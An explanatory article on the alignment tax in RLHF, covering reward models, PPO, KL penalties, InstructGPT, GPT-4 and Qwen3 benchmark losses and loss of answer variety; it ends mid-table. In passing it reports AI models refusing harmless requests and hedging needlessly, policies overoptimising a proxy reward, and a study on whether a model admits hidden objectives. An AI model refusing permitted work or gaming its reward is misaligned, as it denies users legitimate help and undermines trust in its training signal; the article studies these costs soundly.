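# Keeping capability during RLHF: training prompts, the KL coefficient and preference data

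## What is the alignment tax, and how does RLHF cause it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. The same training can make the model worse at things it used to do well, a loss researchers call the alignment tax.

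The standard example of the alignment tax is OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3, a model of up to 175 billion parameters trained on internet text. The resulting model followed instructions far better, and raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But its scores fell below GPT-3's on several public benchmarks, including DROP, which tests reasoning about the content of a passage. One DROP item gives a city's census figures (12.0% of people under 18, 55.2% from 18 to 24, 15.3% from 25 to 44, and so on) and asks which age group had the second most people. The target answer is "25 to 44".

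### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

During pretraining, the first stage of training, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The model gains most of its skills at this stage, but it does not learn to be helpful, because the most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer to it. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments.

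The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to sample prompts, and the model trains on those responses with the same next-token objective. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, most written by their contractors and the rest submitted by OpenAI's customers.

Then comes the reward model. Raters see several responses to one prompt, between four and nine in InstructGPT's case, and rank them. Each pair in the ranking counts as one comparison, so nine responses yield 36. The reward model is itself a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. For a pair in which the rater preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻, the training loss is

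loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a predicted probability that a rater prefers y⁺. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If y⁺ scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Because the loss depends only on the difference, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. A response's correctness affects the loss only to the extent that raters noticed it.

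In the last stage the SFT model becomes the policy, the model that reinforcement learning (RL) changes. The policy writes a response to a training prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the weights towards responses that score well. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference model. The basic objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

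that is, the expected reward minus β times the drift from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that drift. It is the average, over responses that the policy itself generates, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A response that the policy is ten times as likely to give as the reference model contributes log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The coefficient β sets how much reward each nat costs. Nathan Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a penalty of this form.

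During this last stage, the reward model, not a person, scores the responses. InstructGPT's policy trained this way for 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 prompts. The objective averages the reward and the penalty over the training prompts, so a change in the policy's behaviour on some other kind of prompt affects neither.

### The history of the term

The idea of an alignment tax began as a claim about development time. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* that a careful project to build an aligned advanced AI would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever was less, than a project that cut every corner. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates the page to February 2017. He compared the problem to building rockets, where most of the cost goes into preventing explosions.

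The computer scientist Paul Christiano seems to have introduced the word "tax". The earliest use listed in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* is his talk of August 2019, in which he credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to markovial and Dakara's summary on the Alignment Forum's wiki, he thought that either developers could be willing to accept the tax or researchers could reduce it.

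Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic measured the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They ran the same benchmarks on ordinary language models with and without a 4,600-word prompt made up of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. The tax was the difference in scores, and it could be negative. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the two largest. The paper reports these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues used the term for InstructGPT's losses on DROP and similar benchmarks, and this is now its usual meaning in work on RLHF.

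*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) gives that sense a formula. Take a set of benchmarks unrelated to the alignment data, scale each score to lie between 0 and 1, and call the average C. The loss is then

F(π) = C(π_ref) − C(π),

which is positive when alignment training has made the model worse. Two choices are hidden in this. An average can stay level while translation gets worse and coding gets better, so the choice of benchmarks matters. The choice of baseline matters as much. Suppose that SFT costs a model three points and RL costs it one more. The tax is four points against the pretrained model and one point against the SFT model, and both figures are correct. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, whereas the formula above starts from the reference model, which is usually the SFT model. A figure for the alignment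 tax therefore means little until one knows which earlier model it refers to.

### Four costs under one name

F measures lost skill, and the DROP result is an example. Such losses can also appear in conversation. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) shows how catering to human preferences can impair a model over several turns, using a case that opens with a logic puzzle about five executives' parking spaces.

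Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team at the time of InstructGPT, proposed a way of pricing these losses in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: ask how much extra computation the aligned model needs in order to get back to the old score. If it must always write two responses and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (Leike also prices four responses on a tenth of tasks at 40%. The extra cost there is really 30%, since the unaligned model would have had to write one response too.)

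Refusing harmless requests is a different kind of alignment tax, because the model can do the task but declines to. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with safety restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and attracted more users, though he acknowledges that this is only a correlation. Reading and arithmetic benchmarks won't detect this problem, because their questions give the model no reason to refuse.

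A model may also keep its skills but lose variety, so that ten requests for a story produce much the same story. Lambert explains why RL might cause this. The KL penalty is averaged over the responses the policy generates, so a policy that concentrates on one kind of good response is penalized little for dropping other, equally good kinds. SFT can also reduce variety.

Finally, alignment takes money and time, and this sense of the tax is closest to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Ouyang and colleagues report that the RL run for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Leike also counts staff, raters and infrastructure, and guesses that the whole effort came to between 5% and 20% of GPT-3's development cost. It took about nine months, but that had fallen to three by the time he wrote, soon after ChatGPT's release.

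Lost skill is the main concern in what follows. Refusals come in where the instructions that raters receive are what causes them.

### Three causes of lost capability

#### Updates that spill over

A language model uses the same weights for every task, so an update that improves its answers to requests for advice also changes the weights it uses to read census tables. The RL objective doesn't measure this side effect unless the training prompts include something like census tables, and InstructGPT's included few such prompts. In Ouyang and colleagues' breakdown of their customers' prompts, 45.6% asked for open-ended generation and 11.2% for brainstorming, while 2.6% asked questions to be answered from a supplied text and 1.9% asked for information to be extracted. This fits with the fall on DROP, but the breakdown can't show that the mix of prompts caused it.

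Spillover can also help. InstructGPT became better at following instructions in French and at answering questions about code, both of which were very rare in its training data. Whether the side effects help or harm seems to depend partly on the training method. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned a navigation task with absolute directions and were then tested on it with relative ones. RL raised accuracy on the unfamiliar version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. Route-finding has checkable answers, unlike most chat, so the result for RL may not carry over to a reward learned from human preferences. But the experiment suggests that the SFT stage before RLHF could cause some of the harm people blame on RLHF.

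The proposed remedy for spillover is a more diverse set of training prompts. If enough of the prompts are questions about passages, an update that damages the model's reading comprehension will lower the reward on those prompts, and later updates will counteract the damage. This assumes that the reward model scores right answers higher than wrong ones.

#### Drift beyond what the task needs

Many different policies can earn the same reward, and some are much further from the reference model than others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that a policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward. Such changes increase the KL divergence, and they can make the model worse at other tasks if the behaviour that changed was useful there.

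Some evidence links forgetting to how far training moves a model from the original. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who trained models on new tasks with several kinds of SFT and RL. They found that the KL divergence between the original and trained models closely predicted forgetting on older tasks (R² = 0.96), even though they measured it only on the new task's prompts.

The obvious way to limit drift is to raise β, which strengthens the KL penalty. But Ouyang and colleagues included that penalty to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, and it may not protect reading comprehension. KL divergence is also a crude measure of damage because, as Gao and colleagues note, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding very little KL.

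#### A reward that favours the wrong responses

Sometimes the reward model correctly learns what raters prefer, but raters prefer unhelpful answers. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball, even though the pumpkin would very likely explode. They suspect this happened partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. Raters may therefore have rewarded hedging, and the reward model learned that preference. Instructions to reward caution could cause needless refusals in the same way.

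In other cases the reward model mispredicts what the raters prefer. It learns from a limited number of comparisons, and raters often disagree; InstructGPT's agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model's score is therefore a proxy for what people want. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In RLHF this takes the form of overoptimisation, which means raising the proxy's score past the point where true quality stops improving.

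Human ratings are too expensive for anyone to track this curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues built an artificial version. A large "gold" reward model played the part of the human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, smaller proxy models learned from those labels, and policies then trained against the proxies. As training went on, the gold score rose for a while and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under RL followed

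R(d) = d (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Near the start the a term dominates and moving away pays. The logarithm catches up later, and R peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Past that point each further step makes the policy worse by the gold model's lights.

Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that expected quality then still rises with the score, but more slowly. If the noise and the quality have equal variance, expected quality rises by half a point for each point of score. The fall must therefore have another cause, such as unusual responses that the reward model consistently overrates.

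Direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy straight from the comparisons without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits them well when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

The proposed remedy for this third cause is better preference data, which can mean more comparisons, more careful raters, or instructions that put helpfulness ahead of caution.

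Overoptimisation and the alignment tax are easy to confuse, partly because people define overoptimisation differently. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term only for cases where more proxy reward means strictly less true reward, while Lambert applies it to any case where learning too much from a reward harms performance outside the training distribution. Under the narrower definition, a model can have either problem without the other. InstructGPT's decline on DROP was an alignment tax, but the model was still improving by the raters' standard, since they continued to prefer its responses to GPT-3's by a wide margin.

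### Erased skills and hidden ones

A model that scores lower may still have the skill but no longer show it by default. Askell and colleagues' experiment shows that this can happen. Their prompt made small models write worse code, even though it left the weights unchanged and so could not have erased the skill. They presume that the prompt confused the models.

A benchmark's scoring method can also make a model appear to have lost capability. Ouyang and colleagues graded DROP by the overlap between the model's output and the target answer, and cut the output off at the first line break. A model that opens with a courteous sentence and gives the correct answer on the next line would score almost nothing. This could explain some of InstructGPT's apparent loss of capability.

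*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends first running the base model on the failing tasks to confirm that it had the skill, then giving the aligned model a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). If performance recovers, the skill was only suppressed; if even many examples fail to restore it, the guide counts it as forgotten. The guide uses "alignment tax" only for suppressed skills, but the term more commonly covers both. For DROP, the test would mean putting several passages with their questions and short answers before the one being tested, which also shows the model what form of answer the scoring requires.

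Examples tend to help any model, so a few-shot test of the aligned model needs the earlier model, given the same examples, as a control. If the aligned model still does worse, that is evidence of real loss, though not conclusive, because a different prompt might have closed the gap.

Another test is to fine-tune the aligned model briefly on a small amount of data from the task it got worse at and measure how quickly its score recovers. Fast recovery suggests that most of the skill was still in the weights. But fine-tuning can also teach a skill from nothing, so the recovery rate is informative only when compared with how quickly a similar model that never had the skill learns it. Even if the skill was only suppressed, people who ask ordinary questions will get worse answers than the old model gave until someone finds a prompt that restores it.

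## How large is the loss of capability, and when is there none?

After RL, the largest InstructGPT model scored anywhere from well above GPT-3 to less than half of GPT-3's score, depending on the task and the form of the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues published benchmark scores for GPT-3, a model trained with SFT alone, and a model trained with SFT and then PPO, so readers can check at which stage the losses appeared.

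### InstructGPT, stage by stage

The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models. DROP, SQuADv2 and QuAC test question answering about a passage and are scored by F1, which measures overlap with the target answer on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU similarly compares a translation with a reference translation. RTE tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the continuation of a description that makes sense. Both are scored by accuracy, in per cent. Zero-shot prompts have no worked examples, while the few-shot prompts have four for DROP and fifteen for translation.

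| Task | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO minus GPT-3 | PPO minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | −14.45 | −2.71 |
| DROP | few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | −7.49 | −8.07 |
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | −20.62 | −13.99 |
| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | −17.80 | −13.95 |
| QuAC | few-shot | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 | −9.38 | −12.77 |
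| French to English | zero-shot | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | −14.76 | −12.74 |
| French to English | few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | −13.35 | −8.49 |
| HellaSwag | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | −3.2 | +1.8 |
| RTE | zero-shot | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | +14.1 | +13.4 |

The PPO figures are for the model trained without pretraining text. Mixing pretraining text into the updates (PPO-ptx) recovered much of the lost capability.

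On DROP, the training stage that seems to cause the loss depends on whether the prompt includes examples. Without examples, the score falls by 11.74 points from GPT-3 to the SFT model and by only 2.71 more after PPO. With examples, the SFT model scores slightly higher than GPT-3, and the whole loss comes after SFT. GPT-3 was given the same examples, which provides the control that a few-shot test needs. The comparison suggests that the SFT model could still do the task but needed examples to give its answers in the expected form. Examples also raise the PPO model's score, from 13.08 to 27.78, but it remains 7.49 points behind GPT-3. This remaining gap is more likely than the drop without examples to reflect a skill that RL damaged.

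On SQuADv2 and translation, most of the loss comes after SFT whatever the prompt, and adding examples to the prompt recovers little of it. On translation, the PPO model scores 14.76 points below GPT-3 without examples and 13.35 points below with fifteen. On QuAC, where the questions form a conversation about the passage, SFT improves on GPT-3, but PPO then lowers the score by far more than SFT raised it.

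RL produced gains too. GPT-3's 56.3% on RTE is barely better than guessing, since the questions are yes-or-no, and PPO lifted it to 70.4%. The largest gain came on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With a question-and-answer prompt, 25.1% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, against 27.1% for the SFT model and 75.2% for the PPO model, according to classifiers that OpenAI trained to judge them. When the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, 94.4% of the PPO model's answers were true but only 58.8% were informative as well. (The paper also prints scores for two summarisation datasets, but they are identical in all twelve columns, so at least one row is presumably a copying mistake.)

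Subtracting the SFT column from the PPO column doesn't fully isolate the effect of RL, because PPO did not start from the SFT model in the table. That model was trained for 16 passes over the human-written demonstrations. PPO started from a separate SFT run, which used two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in and has no column in the table. The policy therefore probably started closer to GPT-3 than the SFT column suggests. If so, PPO did more of the damage than the subtraction shows, and RL's apparent lack of harm on zero-shot DROP is the least secure result.

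### The choice of baseline

Ouyang and colleagues measured the loss of capability against GPT-3. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is mainly a study of remedies, such as averaging the weights of two models. Its authors describe their method as similar to the InstructGPT paper's, but they measured losses against an instruction-tuned model instead. They made this model by fine-tuning OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT.

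The main experiments used rejection sampling for the RLHF stage. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model picks the best one, the model trains on the chosen responses, and the cycle repeats. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then dropped, so a developer who stopped early would have reported a gain on those benchmarks, where a longer run showed a loss.

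The last two columns of the InstructGPT table show how much the measured loss depends on the baseline. On zero-shot DROP, the loss is 14.45 points by Ouyang and colleagues' method and 2.71 by Lin and colleagues'. On few-shot QuAC, Lin and colleagues' method gives the larger loss, and on few-shot HellaSwag, one method shows a loss and the other a gain.

The pretrained model is the relevant baseline for someone choosing between it and an assistant, while a developer deciding whether to run RL at all needs to compare against the SFT model. The SFT baseline is also usually more useful for judging remedies, because changes to the KL coefficient or RL prompts, or better preference data, take effect during or after reward modelling and can't be expected to undo what SFT did earlier.

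Work on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, uses a similar before-and-after comparison. *SAVeR²* (2026) calls any fall in reasoning performance after safety training a "safety tax", and counts no tax if the score stays level or rises. Counting only falls can overstate the loss when the effects are small. Even if training changed nothing, some benchmark scores would fall by chance while others rose, and adding up only the falls would show a tax.

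### Models that lost little or nothing

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported nearly the opposite of that year's InstructGPT result. Small models suffered "severe" alignment taxes across a wide variety of evaluations, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF on zero-shot language tests and about the same on few-shot ones. That pattern makes sense if RLHF mostly taught the large models what kind of answer to give when a prompt had no examples, since worked examples would give a model the same information without RLHF. RLHF also made models that Anthropic had first fine-tuned on code better at programming, presumably because they followed instructions better.

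In InstructGPT, the tax did not disappear with size. On few-shot DROP, the PPO model scored 3.82 points below GPT-3 at 1.3 billion parameters, 2.97 below at 6 billion and 7.49 below at 175 billion. On few-shot SQuADv2, the losses were 10.75, 9.99 and 17.80 points. The largest model lost the most, both in points and as a share of GPT-3's score. The two projects used different preference data and different training prompts, and either could explain the disagreement. It may also matter that OpenAI trained all three policies against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, which was far smaller than the largest policy.

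OpenAI's own next model showed almost no change on average. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams on GPT-4 before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Individual exams moved much more:

| Exam | Base | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
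| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| SAT Writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |

The chemistry exam has only 60 questions, so the rise of 11.6 points is seven more right answers, which chance could easily produce. The average across exams is more reliable, but it covers only multiple-choice questions. OpenAI said that its way of collecting free-response answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions, which made a fair comparison difficult. Multiple-choice results are also weak evidence about translation or answering from a long passage, where InstructGPT lost the most.

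*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), by a different group, compared the same two stages of GPT-4 and found a loss. It tested the base model and the released one on 14 medical datasets, with and without examples in the prompt, and the base model did 3–5% better. The paper suggests that training for safety and instruction-following caused the difference. That is plausible, though comparing only the first and last models can't show which part of the training was responsible. Together, the two results make it hard to claim either that RLHF left GPT-4's capability intact or that it reduced it much.

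### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Preference training now often comes after other kinds of RL, so it can damage skills the model acquired quite late. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives an example. Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen3-32B in four stages after pretraining. The first was SFT on worked reasoning, and the second was RL on problems whose answers a program or test can check. The third, again SFT, taught the model to answer either with a long chain of thought ("thinking mode") or without one. The fourth, "general RL", covered more than 20 kinds of task and was the only stage that included RLHF in the ordinary sense. Its rewards came partly from automatic checks, partly from a model that compared responses with reference answers, and partly from a reward model trained on human preferences.

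In thinking mode the scores moved as follows:

| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After the SFT stage | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (competition maths) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
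| Arena-Hard (preference on hard prompts) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

These losses are small compared with InstructGPT's. SFT accounts for 1.9 of the 2.4 points lost on AIME'24 and 1.2 of the 2.7 lost on LiveCodeBench, and the rest were lost during general RL. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so the half-point drop there could be sampling noise, even though the Qwen team averaged over 64 attempts at each problem. The 1.5-point drop on LiveCodeBench is a little more convincing, though the table has no error bars.

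With thinking mode off, general RL raised the maths score on AIME'24 from 28.5 to 31.0, and the GPQA-Diamond score from 50.4 to 54.6. The same updates slightly hurt performance with thinking mode on, so the effect depended on how the model was used, much as the effect on DROP depended on whether examples were given.

The Qwen team accepted the loss in exchange for a more versatile model. They suspect that training on a broader range of general tasks weakened the model's specialised ability to solve hard problems, but they did not test this by training on a narrower range. If they are right, more diverse training prompts do not always protect capability.

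Much larger losses appear when the later training is narrow. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters, each for five passes over 1,000 examples of how to handle harmful requests. They tried two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each request with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of thought.

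For the model s1.1-32B, average accuracy on AIME'24, GPQA and MATH500 fell from 63.4% to 56.3% with SafeChain and to 32.5% with DirectRefusal. The DirectRefusal score is below the 40.8% that the underlying Qwen model scored before any reasoning training. In return, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer fell from 60.4% to 30.8% with SafeChain and to 0.8% with DirectRefusal.

This experiment shows that SFT on a small, uniform dataset can badly damage unrelated abilities, but it doesn't measure how much capability is lost in RLHF, because it used no reward model or preference data. All 1,000 examples were about harmful requests, so none trained the model to keep solving equations. The DirectRefusal examples also trained it to cut its reasoning short. Short reasoning may not be harmful in itself, however. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large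 Reasoning Models* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that Zhang and colleagues achieved a better balance of safety and reasoning with shorter traces.

The other two models suggest that the amount of reasoning lost for a given gain in safety is not fixed. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on R1's outputs) lost only one point on GPQA with SafeChain, about two questions. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because SafeChain itself came from a DeepSeek model, so the new training text resembled what the model already wrote. But its harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7% to 42.1%. The third model, LIMO-32B, lost eight points on GPQA with the same data, while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

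In some recent cases, later training did no visible harm. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL left a model's average on six benchmarks outside mathematics essentially unchanged, while two versions of SFT on the same starting model lowered it by 4 to 8 percentage points. This agrees with the earlier findings that RL disturbs old skills less than SFT does, but the training targeted mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

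*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit its factual errors on simple questions, to test whether it would also admit to hidden objectives. The training caused no significant change in scores on GPQA-Diamond, the 2025 AIME papers or 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Like Huang and colleagues' training, it was narrow, yet it seems to have had very little effect on other skills. Neither experiment used human preferences, so they show that later training can preserve old skills, but not that RLHF does.

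### A cost that accuracy scores miss

All of these benchmarks score each answer on its own, so a model could give the same answer every time without lowering its score. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) tested for this loss of variety by sampling ten answers from Qwen3-14B to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and grouping answers whose wording overlapped enough. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single group. On a subset of 200 questions, the pretrained version of the model averaged 9.26 groups per question and gave a single group on 1.0% of questions, compared with 3.58 groups and 28.5% for the released model.

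Users often want a model's samples to agree. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the model gave the same answer ten times, that they pass harmlessly through the body, and more varied answers would not have been better. But people also use disagreement between samples as a warning of uncertainty, and they lose that warning if the model repeats the same wrong answer ten times.

Liu measured the effect with AUROC, the probability that a warning signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. On questions where all the sampled answers fall into a single group, disagreement between samples scores exactly 0.5, which is chance level, because there is no disagreement to measure. The model's uncertainty about each next token, which can be computed from one answer, reached 0.603 on the same questions, so a little information about uncertainty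 remains.

The percentages may be unreliable. Liu is an independent researcher who worked with compressed models on a single Apple computer, and his results depend heavily on answer length. On 50 questions, the share with a single group was 32% when he capped answers at 40 tokens, 10% at 100 tokens and 8% at 200. By his definition, two answers also belong together if their similarity is at least 0.4, so a higher threshold should produce fewer questions with a single group. But the share he reports rises with the threshold, from 28% at 0.3 to 40% at 0.4 and 55% at 0.5, so either the definition or the figures must be wrong. The contrast between the pretrained and released models is more reliable, since both went through the same procedure.

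Liu attributes the loss of variety to preference training, but Qwen3-14B is a poor test of that. The Qwen team distilled this model from larger ones instead of putting it through the four stages described above. The comparison therefore mainly measures the effect of imitating a teacher model, and only indirectly the effect of whatever made the teacher repetitive.

Liu's better evidence comes from Zephyr, an open model with a published checkpoint for each stage. Its developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a direct alignment algorithm. The share of questions with a single group rose from 0% in the pretrained model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. With 200 questions, the rise after DPO amounts to only five questions. The average number of groups fell by about 0.6 at each stage, so SFT and DPO contributed about equally to the decline. Liu also cites work by Zhang and colleagues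 that found a much clearer effect, with a measure of diversity falling from 20.8% to 10.8% after DPO.

Tulu 3, another open model with published checkpoints, lost almost no variety. Its average fell from 9.46 groups in the pretrained model to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and a final round of RL with verifiable rewards. Liu tested the last two steps together, so he can't say which one restored the variety. But the result shows that a model can go through preference training and still give nearly as many different answers as before.

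## Does a more diverse set of training prompts protect capability?

The RL stage applies the reward and the KL penalty only to the policy's responses to the training prompts, which come without example answers or human ratings. If the set has no translation prompts, an update can make the model's translations worse without affecting the reward or the penalty. If it includes them, the reward model can give the worse translations lower scores, and the penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model's translations.

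*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the KL penalty can't guarantee that wider knowledge survives, because it covers only the current task. But in the work by Shenfeld and colleagues that Lambert describes, drift measured only on a new task's prompts closely predicted how much a model forgot elsewhere. A penalty on narrow prompts might therefore still limit some damage to skills that are missing from the training set.

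### Kinds of diversity

A prompt set can be diverse in one respect but not another. It might cover summarising, coding and translating but have instructions only in English, or cover thirty languages but contain only chat prompts.

Prompts can also vary in format, with the same question asked on its own, after several worked examples, or in different words. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of SFT's reputation for memorising to "frozen" prompts, whose instructions stay the same throughout training. On its decision-making tasks, models trained with varied instructions could handle changed ones, and SFT could match or beat RL. Frozen prompts might explain results like SFT's failure in the navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues.

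Safety training needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used 1,000 harmful prompts and added 1,000 harmless ones to avoid excessive refusals. Responses to the harmful prompts were scored for safety, and responses to the harmless ones for helpfulness. The helpfulness reward matters as much as the extra prompts, since a safety score alone could be high for a refusal of a harmless request.

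Prompts also differ in difficulty, which affects how much RL can learn from them.

### InstructGPT's prompts

The RL prompts for InstructGPT came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with models. Ouyang and colleagues left out requests from customers' finished products. They removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that shared a long opening, and kept at most 200 prompts from each user so that one customer's template couldn't fill the set. They filtered out personal information and never split a user's prompts between training and testing. About 31,000 prompts remained for RL. More than 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

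Contractors sorted the prompts for the reward model into these categories:

| Use | Share |
|---|---|
| Open-ended generation | 45.6% |
| Questions without a supplied text | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |

If the RL prompts had the same mix, only about 800 of them asked questions about a supplied text. Translation has no category. Reading comprehension and translation, where the PPO model fell furthest behind the SFT model, therefore had little direct protection. But thin coverage doesn't always lead to a loss. Classification was also rare, and the score on RTE, a classification task, rose by 13 points when the prompt contained no examples.

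Few-shot prompts may also have been scarce in the RL set. The contractors wrote some, each with an instruction and several worked examples, but these went into the SFT and reward-model sets. The RL set contained only customers' prompts, some of which may have included examples.

### The comparison with FLAN and T0

FLAN and T0 offer another way to build a diverse training set. Each is a collection of public language datasets that covers many tasks, with an instruction attached to each task. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each collection and, for each, kept the checkpoint that their reward model scored highest. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4%.

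Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. First, public datasets are weighted towards tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, they think it is hard to make public datasets as varied as what real users type.

The comparison shows the value of training on the requests that a model will actually receive. It doesn't isolate diversity, because InstructGPT also had a reward model and RL, which the other two lacked. OpenAI's SFT model is a fairer comparison. Raters preferred the FLAN model to the SFT model only 29.8% of the time and the T0 model only 26.8% of the time, even though the SFT model had trained on about 13,000 prompts instead of a million examples. This comparison doesn't isolate the prompts either, because the answers also differed.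 Contractors wrote OpenAI's demonstrations to suit this kind of request.

The result also doesn't show that old skills survived. The raters judged responses to customers' requests, and InstructGPT did well on those even as it got worse on SQuADv2. A model trained on FLAN could have kept more of its reading comprehension and still been rated lower. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the broadest model would be trained on both kinds of data.

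### Changing the prompts and nothing else

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, changed one ingredient of preference training at a time. They began with Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model based on Llama 2, and scored each result on 11 benchmarks in six categories. Their best average improved as follows, until they changed the prompts:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 56.8 |
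| DPO on UltraFeedback, the best of 14 preference datasets | 61.0 |
| PPO on the same data | 62.2 |
| PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of 13 billion | 62.8 |
| The same, with more maths and coding prompts | 62.4 |

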